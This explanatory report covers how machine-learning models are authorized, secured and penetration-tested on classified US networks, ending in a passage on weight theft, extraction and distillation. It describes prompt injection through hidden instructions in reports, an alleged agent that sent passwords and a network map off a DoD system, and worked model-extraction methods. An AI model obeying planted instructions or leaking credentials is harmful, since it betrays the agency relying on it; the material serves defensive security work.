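# Securing and penetration-testing machine-learning models in classified environments

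## What is a classified environment, and what does a model change in it?

A classified environment is a set of computers, networks, rooms and people that a government has approved for handling information whose disclosure would harm national security. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have run machine-learning models in such environments for years, for instance to spot vehicles in aerial images. More recently they have brought in large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Commercial companies build these models outside the classified environment. Securing such a model means protecting it from theft, stopping it from passing secrets to the wrong person, and making sure nobody has tampered with its behaviour. In a penetration test, an authorised team tries to defeat those protections and reports how far it got. Most of the published rules are American,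 and many come from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which many documents since late 2025 call the Department of War.

### Levels, compartments and national security systems

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm an official can reasonably expect from a leak. The levels are Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Britain also has three tiers, but its lowest, Official, covers routine government business. Only officials with "original classification authority" can make the first decision to classify information, and anyone who later quotes or summarizes their material must carry over its marking.

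The markings are not always reliable. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force told industry in August 2026 that hundreds of officials hold this authority and work with outdated programs, leading to high error rates and frequent overclassification. In October the deputy secretary of defense ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools. Software that controls access to documents usually relies on their markings, so a model that serves documents to users inherits the errors.

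A clearance at a given level does not give access to every document at that level. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis, or derived from them. Agencies divide it into compartments, each with its own list of people who have access, so two analysts with the same Top Secret clearance may be able to read different documents. SCI works more like a set of restrictions within the existing levels, though people often take it for a fourth level above Top Secret. For missions that involve SCI, DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) refers staff to existing department and intelligence-community policies instead of covering the compartments itself.

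US law has a separate category for computer systems, called national security systems. Under section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, a system qualifies if an agency or its contractor uses it for intelligence, for cryptology tied to national security, for command of military forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or for another purpose critical to a military or intelligence mission. Payroll and similar office work do not count as mission-critical. A system also qualifies if it permanently operates under procedures for classified information. A targeting computer on a ship is therefore a national security system even if nothing on it is secret, and stricter security rules apply to it than to an ordinary government website.

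### Separated networks and the air gap

DoD keeps information of different classification levels on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material, including SCI. Both classified networks have an air gap, a separation from the internet and from less trusted networks. The term is a little misleading, since both networks send encrypted traffic over long-distance lines to bases around the world, and people move data on and off them every day. The gap means that data can move between these networks and the internet only through a controlled transfer.

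The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DoD's networks, sorts cloud services on a separate scale of Impact Levels, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* explains. Level 2 is for public information, and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which carries handling restrictions. Level 5 is the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Level 6 is for data up to Secret. DoD also refers to a Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

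To import a model onto a classified network, staff on the less trusted side typically check the supplier's digital signature, scan the files for malware and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. They then write the files to approved media, or send them through a one-way link or a filtering gateway (a "cross-domain solution"). Staff on the classified side scan the files again, recompute the hash and install the model. Moving data out is harder, because a reviewer has to establish that nothing classified is in the text or in hidden fields of the file. As a result, updates tend to arrive late, and the company that built the model cannot monitor it over the internet as it would a commercial service. To see how the model behaves in use, the company needs the agency's agreement to have cleared staff or monitoring software on the classified side.

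A matching hash proves that a file did not change in transit, but not that it is harmless. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently once someone had moved it to a classified one without adequate review, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. There is no public evidence that this has happened on SIPRNet or JWICS, but the risk is worse for a model than for a program because of how models are made.

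### The parts of a deployed model

DoD treats an AI system as an infrastructure layer (hardware, operating system, network and serving software) together with models and data. For a language model on a classified network, that comes down to these parts:

- The weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that together determine its behaviour. A model with 70 billion of them, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a thumb.
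- The serving software, which loads the weights, queues requests and returns answers. It is ordinary code with ordinary bugs.
- The accelerators, graphics processors or similar chips that do the arithmetic. While a request runs, their memory holds both the weights and the user's text.
- The retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents from which the system adds passages to the model's input. It may well be the most sensitive thing on the machine.
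- The prompts: the operator's standing instructions plus whatever the user types.
- The outputs, which are answers or, where the model works as an agent, commands to other software.
- The logs of prompts and outputs. They show what analysts wanted to know, and a foreign service might value that above the answers.

Training and inference are separate activities, often in separate buildings with separate owners. Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In training, software runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for all the weights. Further training on example conversations and on ratings of answers turns the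 model into an assistant. In inference, the finished model is put to use, and its weights stay fixed while the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. What a user types doesn't change the weights unless someone later trains the model on the logs.

When an agency imports a commercial model and only runs inference, people outside the air gap have already determined the model's behaviour. If the agency then trains the model on its own classified reports, the weights may hold traces of those reports and need the same protection.

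### How a model differs from ordinary software

An image model learns which trucks to flag from its training data, not from a rule a programmer wrote, so anyone who controls that data has some control over the model. DoD warns in its guide that failure to secure the data can leave a model trained to make misinformed choices. Models are also harder to inspect than conventional programs. A reviewer can read a conventional program's source code, though slowly and imperfectly, and find the line that sends a file to the wrong address. A model instead consists of billions of numbers, and a malware scanner has no known signature to match against them. DoD also notes that AI systems may keep changing while in operation, as staff update the training data or add new models, so an inspection can go out of date even if the code stays the same.

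A model's failures are statistical. It may handle a request correctly thousands of times and fail on a slight rewording, and because serving software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A conventional bug tends to recur whenever the same input does, and a developer can fix it and show that it is gone. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that GenAI.mil, DoD's portal for unclassified chatbot use, drew over 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. At that volume, even one serious failure per hundred thousand prompts would come to hundreds of failures. The average rate is also a poor guide once an attacker chooses the inputs.

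A language model also does not strictly separate instructions from data. A well-written database program handles a command separately from the text it operates on, so the text cannot become a command. A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Special markers may separate them, but following the markers is a learned behavior and, like the model's other learned behaviors, is not guaranteed. A sentence in a document can therefore act as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Intelligence agencies are particularly exposed because much of their work is collecting documents that adversaries wrote.

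A fourth change concerns classification itself. As Williams also pointed out, details that look unclassified individually can reveal something classified when combined. A model with a retrieval store combines details in seconds for whoever asks. DoD recommends that system owners review the outputs of their AI systems to see whether the system needs a new security category, at the latest at re-authorization (the periodic renewal of its permission to run). Reviews at that interval seem too infrequent for a system that produces new documents all day.

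### Who can still attack

Removing the internet removes the attacker who sits abroad and probes a public address. It leaves several others.

A foreign intelligence service can work through suppliers. A commercial model depends on chips, drivers, open-source libraries, purchased data and web pages that anyone can edit, and tampering at any of these points reaches the classified network through approved channels, with valid signatures and matching hashes. An insider already has an account and a plausible reason to be logged on. Depending on his job, he may be able to copy the weights, read the logs or plant a document in the retrieval store.

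Some models run on drones, vehicles or laptops with forward units, and anyone who captures the device has the weights and can study them for as long as they like. Keeping models in data centres avoids this. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's classified deployment as cloud-only, with no models on edge devices, though the stated reason was to rule out use in autonomous weapons.

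Careless users mean no harm, but they may well be the most common threat. IBTimes UK, relaying an October 2026 investigation by WIRED, reported that an Accenture contractor had allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a DoD production environment used by several intelligence agencies. The agent reportedly ran for about two months with administrative access, and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit. The environment was on NIPRNet, and the agent could not have reached that website from an air-gapped network. Carelessness would still cause damage on an air-gapped network, for example when a user pastes a Secret paragraph into the wrong system or carries an unreviewed tool across on a disc because the official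 route takes weeks.

### Which models run on classified networks in late 2026

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) on classified US government networks. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Anthropic's Claude was still the only chatbot on those networks in February 2026 and was supplied through third parties. One of the routes was Maven, a set of military intelligence and targeting tools from the contractor Palantir.

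The relationship then broke down because DoD wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, DoD designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

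The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court ruled, two to one, that it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates, and it required no finding of malice. The judges also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks. Whether this justified the designation is a legal and political dispute, but any vendor that trains and updates its own model has the same technical means of changing it. OpenAI, for example, says that it keeps full discretion over the safety software around its models on classified networks, updates the classifiers that check their use, and has its own cleared engineers on hand.

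On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight other companies for Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An agreement precedes deployment, and DoD gave no dates. Breaking Defense learned that some of the companies were still finalizing details. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that DoD had released almost nothing about the contracts, and asked why it had picked Reflection, which had not yet released any model publicly.

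The best evidence of actual use comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of DoD's research and engineering. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, all of the Maven work months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven's users by then had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael is a party to the dispute, so his remark that they liked ChatGPT a lot better than Claude deserves some caution. (GenAI.mil, which offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, is a separate, unclassified service at Impact Level 5.)

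It is unclear whether the last tenth moved on time. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether DoD used Claude at all, he said it did not do so for war or supply-chain activities, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a write-up of the interview by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. His answer did not rule out other uses. In May, Breaking Defense had noted reports that the National Security Agency, part of DoD, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. ChatGPT and Grok are therefore the commercial models with the clearest public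 evidence of classified military use. Claude is probably gone from the main military systems but still on some secret networks.

DoD still considers these arrangements unsettled. In a memorandum of 27 October (summarized in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*), Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud providers should obtain authorization, network access and accounts on classified networks, and whether a single approval could serve several parts of the department. The study is to begin by 26 November and take up to a year, unless DoD grants an extension.

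## What requirements must a model meet before it runs on a classified network?

A model may run on a classified US network once an authorizing official has reviewed evidence about the whole system, judged the remaining risk acceptable and signed an authorization to operate. No US rule sets a score that the model must reach. The authorization process follows the Risk Management Framework, which applies to all kinds of computer systems. The framework was written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets technical standards for the US government. DoD has added guidance for AI, and Congress and the White House have ordered more.

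### The Risk Management Framework

The framework has seven steps:

1. Prepare. The organization names who is responsible for what and draws the system's boundary, which determines what the eventual authorization covers.
2. Categorize. The system's owner lists the kinds of information it will handle and rates how much harm a failure would do.
3. Select. The owner picks security controls to match those ratings from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of more than a thousand. Each has a code: AC-3, for example, is the third control in the access-control family.
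4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and write down how each one works.
5. Assess. An assessor checks whether the controls work and reports those that do not.
6. Authorize. The authorizing official reads the security plan, the assessor's report and the "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses with a responsible person and a date for each. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses.
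7. Monitor. Staff keep checking the system, and a change or a new threat can send it back to an earlier step.

CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, governs the second and third steps for national security systems. In an October 2023 memorandum, DoD required the same controls for all of its systems, including those that are not national security systems.

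Under CNSSI 1253 the owner rates three kinds of failure as low, moderate or high: loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), loss of integrity (someone alters something) and loss of availability (the system is down). Civilian agencies take the highest of the three ratings and apply it to everything. CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings apart. Write B_C(x) for the set of controls that goes with a confidentiality rating of x, and B_I(y) and B_A(z) for the equivalent sets for integrity and availability. The starting set of controls is then

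B = B_C(x) ∪ B_I(y) ∪ B_A(z)

and there are 3³ = 27 possible combinations of ratings. Overlays, which are ready-made sets of additions and changes for a particular situation, adjust this starting set, and one of them is for classified information. The owner can also drop or alter individual controls, a process called tailoring, but has to explain each departure in the security plan so that the authorizing official can see it.

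### An authorization for the machine, evidence for the model

Version 2 of DoD's tailoring guide, from July 2025, applies this procedure to AI. The guide is mostly advice, and DoD components may meet the underlying requirements in their own way. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but DoD wants staff to use it when they review those systems each year.

The infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate, but the model does not. Staff assess the model under a shorter procedure called Assess Only, which DoD uses for products that are parts of a system. They add the results to the authorization package of the server or cloud service that hosts the model. An assessor reviews the combined package, and the authorizing official makes one decision about all of it.

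The evidence on the model should cover where the organization acquired it, how its makers trained it, what scans and tests found, and how staff will control changes. DoD also wants a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components. The approval route depends on the hardware. On-premises servers and weapons that use AI go through the full framework, while cloud services have to meet DoD's separate cloud requirements. If the model runs on a portable device that DoD has already approved, its evidence goes into the package that covers the device.

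Adding a model to an approved system will therefore typically not require a new authorization, although the authorizing official makes the final decision and DoD expects a new authorization if the risk changes. This is practical because companies replace their models every few months, and classified networks would always run old ones if each replacement needed the full procedure. But a new model can change what a system does far more than a new server would, and DoD does not specify how large a change must be to require a new authorization.

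DoD also tells authorizing officials that they are not responsible for a model's performance, though they should consider performance figures when making their decisions. For a language model, performance is hard to separate from security. If a model summarizing a report follows an instruction that an adversary hid in it, the result is both poor performance and an attack on the system.

Under the guide, when staff find a high or critical weakness in the infrastructure, administrators fix it and the AI team retests the model in case the fix has changed how it runs. If nobody can fix the weakness before deployment, the official can either refuse or go ahead and record a justification in the plan of action and milestones. An official may also accept a system without monitoring, given a documented reason and an exception to policy. That seems generous, since DoD elsewhere in the guide describes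 the ability to monitor AI systems as "of utmost importance".

An appendix lists attacks alongside controls against them. DoD took the attacks from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit MITRE maintains, and grouped them by stage: acquisition, development, use and monitoring. The appendix lists 23 attacks on systems in use, including model extraction, evasion and flooding the system with junk data. DoD lists about 120 controls against these attacks and marks whether each control applies to the infrastructure layer, the model or both. The marks for models are the main addition in version 2.

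DoD's mapping is loose. All 23 entries share one paragraph of general advice, and nothing links a particular attack to a particular control. A system owner worried about extraction has to work out which of the 120 controls would slow it down. Penetration testing (CA-8) is on the list for development but not on the list for use, although an enemy would attack the deployed system. An owner can still add it. DoD's description of the appendix as "a reasonable starting point" is about right.

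### A summarizing model on a Secret network

Suppose a military headquarters wants a language model to summarize Secret field reports for 300 analysts. The model has open weights, which anyone can download, and it will run on a server that already has an authorization to operate on the headquarters' Secret network. An analyst picks a report, and the model returns a one-page summary. It cannot search for other documents, send messages or run commands.

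The owner first categorizes the system. The executive order on classification defines Secret by "serious" damage, but FIPS 199, the federal standard for these ratings, uses that word for a moderate loss and reserves "high" for severe or catastrophic ones, so the label Secret does not determine the rating. The owner here rates confidentiality high because the server will hold thousands of reports and a log of analysts' questions, and an enemy would learn more from the collection than from any single report. The owner rates integrity moderate, since a planner might act on a wrong summary but can open the original, and availability low, because analysts can read the reports themselves if the server is down. Under the civilian rule, the single high rating would have forced the headquarters to buy backup equipment it does not need. If the server's existing authorization assumed a lower confidentiality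 rating, the authorizing official would have to decide whether to re-categorize the whole system.

Next, the owner selects the controls. The model inherits many from the server, including the locked room, the network boundary and the identity cards that analysts use to log on. The owner then checks DoD's lists for missing controls and adds provenance (SR-4), integrity checks on the model's files (SI-7), checks on inputs (SI-10) and filtering of outputs (SI-15). The owner drops the control on wireless access because the server has no radio, and records this in the security plan.

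The team now gathers evidence on the model:

- For provenance, they record which company trained the model, where they obtained the files, and the hash and signature of each. They also ask what data the company trained it on. The published answer is likely to be a few vague paragraphs, and the team should write that down as a gap.
- The bill of materials lists the serving software and its libraries, so that staff can look each version up in public databases of known flaws. It reveals nothing about the weights, which are just one very large entry.
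- Scans of the files find no malware. A scan of the server finds a critical flaw in one of the libraries. Administrators install a newer version, and the team repeats its tests.
- For the tests, analysts grade 200 summaries of ordinary reports and find that 9 leave out something important. The team then hides an instruction in each of 400 other reports. The model obeys 22 of them, and after the engineers add a filter it obeys 6.

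The rate of 1.5 percent (six in 400) applies only to the kinds of hidden instruction that the team thought of. Somebody has to record this residual risk in the plan of action and milestones, in an entry that lists the weakness, the worst likely result (one analyst reads a misleading summary), the filter, the person responsible and a review date. The form doesn't fit this risk very well, because DoD expects staff to track such entries until they close them, as they would with a library that needs an update. No one knows how to make a language model ignore every hidden instruction, so an accurate entry would stay open for as long as the model runs.

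The authorizing official approves the system with conditions. The screen must show each summary beside the original report, the team must repeat all 400 tests whenever the model or the serving software changes, and any new ability requires a new review. If the headquarters later let the same model search every document on the server and send messages, the same 1.5 percent could mean a leak, and the old evidence would no longer support the approval.

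### What Congress and the White House have ordered

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, made some of this advice legally binding on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address prompt injection, model extraction, tampering, data leakage and supply-chain attacks. It must also cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and "serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. DoD must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and train its staff. In a separate report to Congress, it must assess its current practices, including the risk from AI software that staff use without permission and from models made in hostile countries.

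U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires DoD to write a security framework for the companies that develop, store or host AI for the department. The framework must cover model weights, source code and training data, with requirements in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. For the most capable models, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of a national security system, so a company could have to guard a model's weights on its own commercial premises almost as if they were classified. Congress also told DoD to weigh that protection against how much it would slow AI development, so the final requirements could be much milder.

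In June 2026, President Trump added a third set of orders, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and covers the intelligence agencies as well as DoD. Its main aim is faster adoption, but it also requires that no supplier be able to disable or secretly change a model that the armed forces depend on. For security, it orders a governance policy, baseline security practices and a standard set of test methods.

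| Due date in 2026 | What is due | Ordered in |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | DoD-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | Section 1512 |
| 16 June | Progress update to Congress on the framework for companies | Section 1513 |
| 31 August | Report to Congress on DoD's AI security practices | Section 1512 |
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 |
| 3 September | Classified annex to the memorandum | NSPM-11 |
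| 3 October | Baseline security practices, for White House review | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October | Standard test methods, for White House review | NSPM-11 |
| No date | The framework for companies itself | Section 1513 |

All of these dates have passed, but it is unclear whether DoD and the other agencies met any of them. The lack of public confirmation is weak evidence either way, because the reports under the defence act go to congressional committees and Congress did not order DoD to publish them. The October date in NSPM-11 is for submitting drafts to White House officials, who review them before any publication.

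The governance policy may have been delayed. The Committee on National Security Systems shares responsibility for it, and a week after NSPM-11 the president signed another memorandum that re-established the committee. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a member of the National Security Council staff now chairs the committee, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for all national security systems. So the committee had 90 days to write a new policy while it was also reorganizing. In late October, DoD also ordered the study of up to a year on how commercial AI should obtain authorization on classified networks, which would be odd if a finished policy already answered that question.

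The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is not yet law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and that an unresolved dispute over total defence spending stood in the way. Until Congress passes it, DoD must carry out sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act.

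### The suspension of CMMC

Section 1513 directs DoD to build its framework for companies on existing programs where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). DoD uses CMMC to check how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks. CMMC doesn't govern models on classified networks, but it is relevant because a supplier may keep DoD's unclassified information on the same company networks where it builds and stores its models. A thief who breaks into those networks could steal the models without crossing an air gap.

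CMMC has three levels, and DoD planned to phase it in over three years. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and lets contractors assess themselves. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors that handle controlled unclassified information to pay an accredited outside assessor. DoD suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones on 13 July. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported that small suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit. On 3 September, a DoD procurement official ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

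According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), contractors whose agreements contain the standard clause on defence information must still report cyber incidents and follow SP 800-171, NIST's list of requirements for networks that hold such information. DoD now relies on the companies' own assessments and on selected government-led ones. The savings may also be smaller than the complaints suggest. MeriTalk cites government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself, so roughly two thirds of the cost would remain.

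A task force has since reviewed the program and outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The suspension leaves section 1513 with a weak foundation. Congress wants some companies to protect their AI models about as well as the government protects its national security systems, but DoD has just stopped requiring outside proof that companies meet a much lower standard.

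### NIST's overlays and other countries' rules

NIST has been working on overlays for AI, so that each office would not have to choose from the full catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 it proposed five, for generative assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In early 2026 these were still outlines and drafts. Once finished, they would bind classified systems only if the Committee on National Security Systems or an individual agency adopted them, because NIST's authority over federal computer security does not cover national security systems.

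Australia, Britain and NATO have published similar rules. Australia's Information Security Manual uses a six-step process close to NIST's and labels each control with the classification levels at which it applies, which DoD's AI guide does not do. Any Top Secret system needs authorization from the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, or from a delegate. In 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence moved from one-off accreditation to Secure by Design, in which the people who run a program are responsible for its security risk throughout its life. A separate British directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, mostly assigns responsibilities and leaves technical limits to the teams. NATO requires a security authority to accredit any system that handles its classified information, but its public documents on AI are largely statements of principle.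 None of the three has published a pass mark for a model on a classified system either.

### How much is enough?

These requirements arguably name controls without specifying how much of each is enough. DoD lists input validation, for example, but doesn't specify what share of hostile inputs a model must withstand. It concedes in the guide that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which criteria are sufficient. It also largely ignores differences between classification levels, so the same tables apply to a chatbot on NIPRNet and one on a Secret network. Each DoD organization sets its own risk tolerance. Two authorizing officials could therefore read the package for the summarizing model and reach opposite decisions, both within the rules. DoD wants offices to reuse each other's evidence instead of testing everything again, but an official who cannot tell how strict the first office was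 has good reason to start over.

Still, a fixed limit would probably work worse. A ceiling of 1 percent on obeyed instructions would reject the summarizing model, whose failures mislead one reader who has the original report open on the same screen. It would admit an agent that can delete files and has a failure rate of 0.5 percent. A threshold alone would also reward poor testing, because weak attacks produce a low failure rate. CMMC gives another reason to be wary of uniform checks. Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, said on 9 September that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment captures a single point in time.

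An authorizing official should still judge each system individually, but needs test results that are comparable across offices. DoD could standardize the tests without standardizing the pass mark by specifying which attacks to try, how many attempts to make and how to report the results, with more attempts required at higher classification levels. The test methods due under NSPM-11 could do this if they are specific enough. Without standard tests, the official is mostly under pressure to approve. The president has told agencies to make the most advanced models available without delay, the official usually belongs to the same part of DoD as the commander who wants the tool, and it is hard to refuse a commander based on a figure that no other office uses.

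## How are models stolen or made to leak data, and what stops it?

A thief can copy a model by taking the files that hold its weights, calculating the weights from the model's answers (model extraction), or training another model to imitate those answers (distillation). Other attacks extract information about the model's training data.

The harm from theft depends on the model. The summarizing model in the earlier example has open weights, so a foreign service can download it. A study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organization, notes that guarding individual copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. But if the headquarters trains the model further on Secret reports, its copy becomes worth guarding, because the new weights may contain pieces of those reports. A closed commercial model is worth stealing from the start, although its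 developer also holds copies, and a company office may be easier to steal from than a guarded military server.

### Taking the weight files

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the exact model without monitoring or restrictions, and avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

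RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, using published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. Only five are specific to AI, including extraction and distillation. The rest are ordinary hacking, burglary and espionage, such as exploiting an unpatched program, using a stolen password, bribing an employee, taking a forgotten backup or staging an armed break-in. RAND found real cases of the great majority, though mostly against other kinds of systems.

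The experts also scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminal groups and disgruntled employees but feasible for capable states. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about side-channel attacks, in which a spy picks up a machine's electrical, radio or acoustic emissions. Many thought these too slow to steal a whole set of weights, but a spy could still use them to steal a short secret such as an encryption key. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so they are a poor guide to an attacker's chances against a classified facility.

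The software and chips that run models also have weak points. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program on a machine read data that another had left in the graphics processor's memory, possibly including a model's weights or answers. File permissions on the weights don't stop this kind of attack, because the intruder never has to open the weight files.

### Calculating a model from its answers

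Extraction is easiest to see with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a list of d numbers into a probability. An agency might use one to flag suspicious logins. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which rearranges to ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b

The right-hand side is a plain linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. Each answer gives the attacker one such equation, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. Take a model with two inputs, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The attacker doesn't know these values and sends three queries:

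| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker now has the whole model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this on commercial services, attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognized handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees have no such equation to solve, so the team used the exact confidence value to identify the branch an input had followed, and mapped the tree branch by branch. The largest tree, on a service called BigML, took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. These copies agreed with the originals on every input the team tested.

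Nobody can do this to a whole language model, which has billions of weights and many layers between prompt and answer. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that part of one is surprisingly easy to extract. A language model reduces the prompt to h numbers, then multiplies them by a table of weights W to get one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The attack targeted W, which is the model's last layer.

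The attack works because h is much smaller than l. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000. Every answer is a list of 32,000 scores, but the lists can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. If a model had only three tokens and h were 2, each answer would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker who collected enough points could see that they form a plane and measure its tilt, which W determines.

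In the full attack, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and puts the score lists side by side in a matrix Q. Since Q = W·H, where H holds the model's hidden-state values for each prompt, the rank of Q (the number of independent directions in it) equals h. The singular value decomposition of Q then yields W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker has the last layer except for a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual transformer design, nobody can recover W exactly from the scores. An attacker could in principle narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but Carlini and colleagues know of no efficient way to do it.

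Commercial services returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The team could reconstruct the full list of scores by boosting a few tokens at a time into the top group and then subtracting the bonus. Recovering the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the team recovered only the hidden dimension, h, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the team deleted the data. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

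The last layer of LLaMA 65B holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total, which is too few for a thief to run the model. Older methods that recover deeper layers rely on features that language models lack, such as inputs that an attacker can change by tiny amounts. RAND's experts disagreed about whether extracting a full model is feasible, and their views ranged from very easy to obviously impossible. The public evidence so far supports the sceptics. But many military models are much smaller than a chatbot, and an adversary who copies an intruder detector can practise evading it in private.

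### Training an imitation

In distillation, the attacker sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. The copy has different weights and may have a different design, but it learns the original's skills on the topics the prompts covered. Developers use the same technique legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

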